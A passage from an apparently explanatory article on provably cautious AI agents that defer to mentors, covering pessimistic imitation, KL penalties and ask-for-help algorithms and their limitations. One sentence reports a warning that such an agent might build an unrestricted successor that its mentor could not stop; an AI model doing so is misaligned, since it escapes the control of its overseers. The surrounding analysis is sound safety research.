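A mentor may also take over when the situation is already dangerous, since, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, each mentor has to continue from whatever the other policies have done. Suppose the optimising part drives a robot fast towards a crowded doorway, a manoeuvre with many precedents, and control then passes at random to a mentor. A mentor who would never have approached at that speed may be unable to avoid a collision. The injury would happen under the mentor's control, so the theorem would still hold.

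The simplicity condition is also demanding. L has to be about a million if K(E) + C is 20 bits, and about 10³⁰ if it is 100 bits. Recognising an open drug cupboard from camera images could easily take thousands of bits. Raising L to cover such events also raises the limit on safety handovers and weakens the bound on performance. Some harms, such as a breach of confidentiality that consists of ordinary actions in an unusual combination, might not count as novel for any practical L.

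Conversely, the agent avoids harmless events if they are simple and new. It can't achieve a result that none of its mentors could, even one that everyone would welcome. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify their safety. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

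Finally, no computer can run the agent as defined. Its prior combines the predictions of all programs, including some that run forever without producing an answer. Limiting the programs' running time, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes the prior computable, but computing it is still extremely slow. They consider their own agent tractable only with very simple classes of models.

### Versions a computer could run

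Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments and leave computable approximations to future work. They cite research suggesting that neural networks succeed partly because they approximate this kind of prior, which might make a practical version feasible. For now, the closest computable methods still have the agent ask for help when unsure, but they are somewhat less general.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies pessimism to copying a demonstrator. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and underestimates the probability of each action by using the lowest value that any model gives. Suppose one model predicts that a nurse will open a cupboard with 30% probability and otherwise walk past, while another predicts that she will always walk past. The imitator then never opens the cupboard, walks past with 70% probability, and asks the nurse with the remaining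 30%.

Such an imitator can serve as the base policy for a reward-maximising agent. Designers often penalise an agent for straying from a trusted base policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the base policy gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, choosing it with certainty incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an ordinary Bayesian imitator may give small probabilities to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it hasn't ruled them out. The agent can then take those actions and accept the finite penalty. A pessimistic imitator gives such actions a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. In the extreme case, though, it gives every action a probability of zero, and the agent can do nothing.

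Plaut and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee of the computable methods. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* dealt only with safety, but their newer algorithm also ensures high reward. It describes each state by n numbers and predicts what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is further away than a threshold, it asks for help again. When the agent runs for 10,000 steps and each state is described by a single number, such as the position along a corridor of length 1, the threshold is 0.01.

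Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes a separate run. If the agent falls down a stairwell and the mentor would not have, every later step counts against it, unlike in the guarantees for Mentee and Golden Handcuffs. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 32,000 questions in a million steps (3%) with one number and about 590,000 (59%) with 12 numbers.

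The guarantee assumes that the mentor's choice in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. It also requires a perfect measure of similarity, under which a closed drug cupboard and an open one would be far apart even if their camera images look much alike. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.
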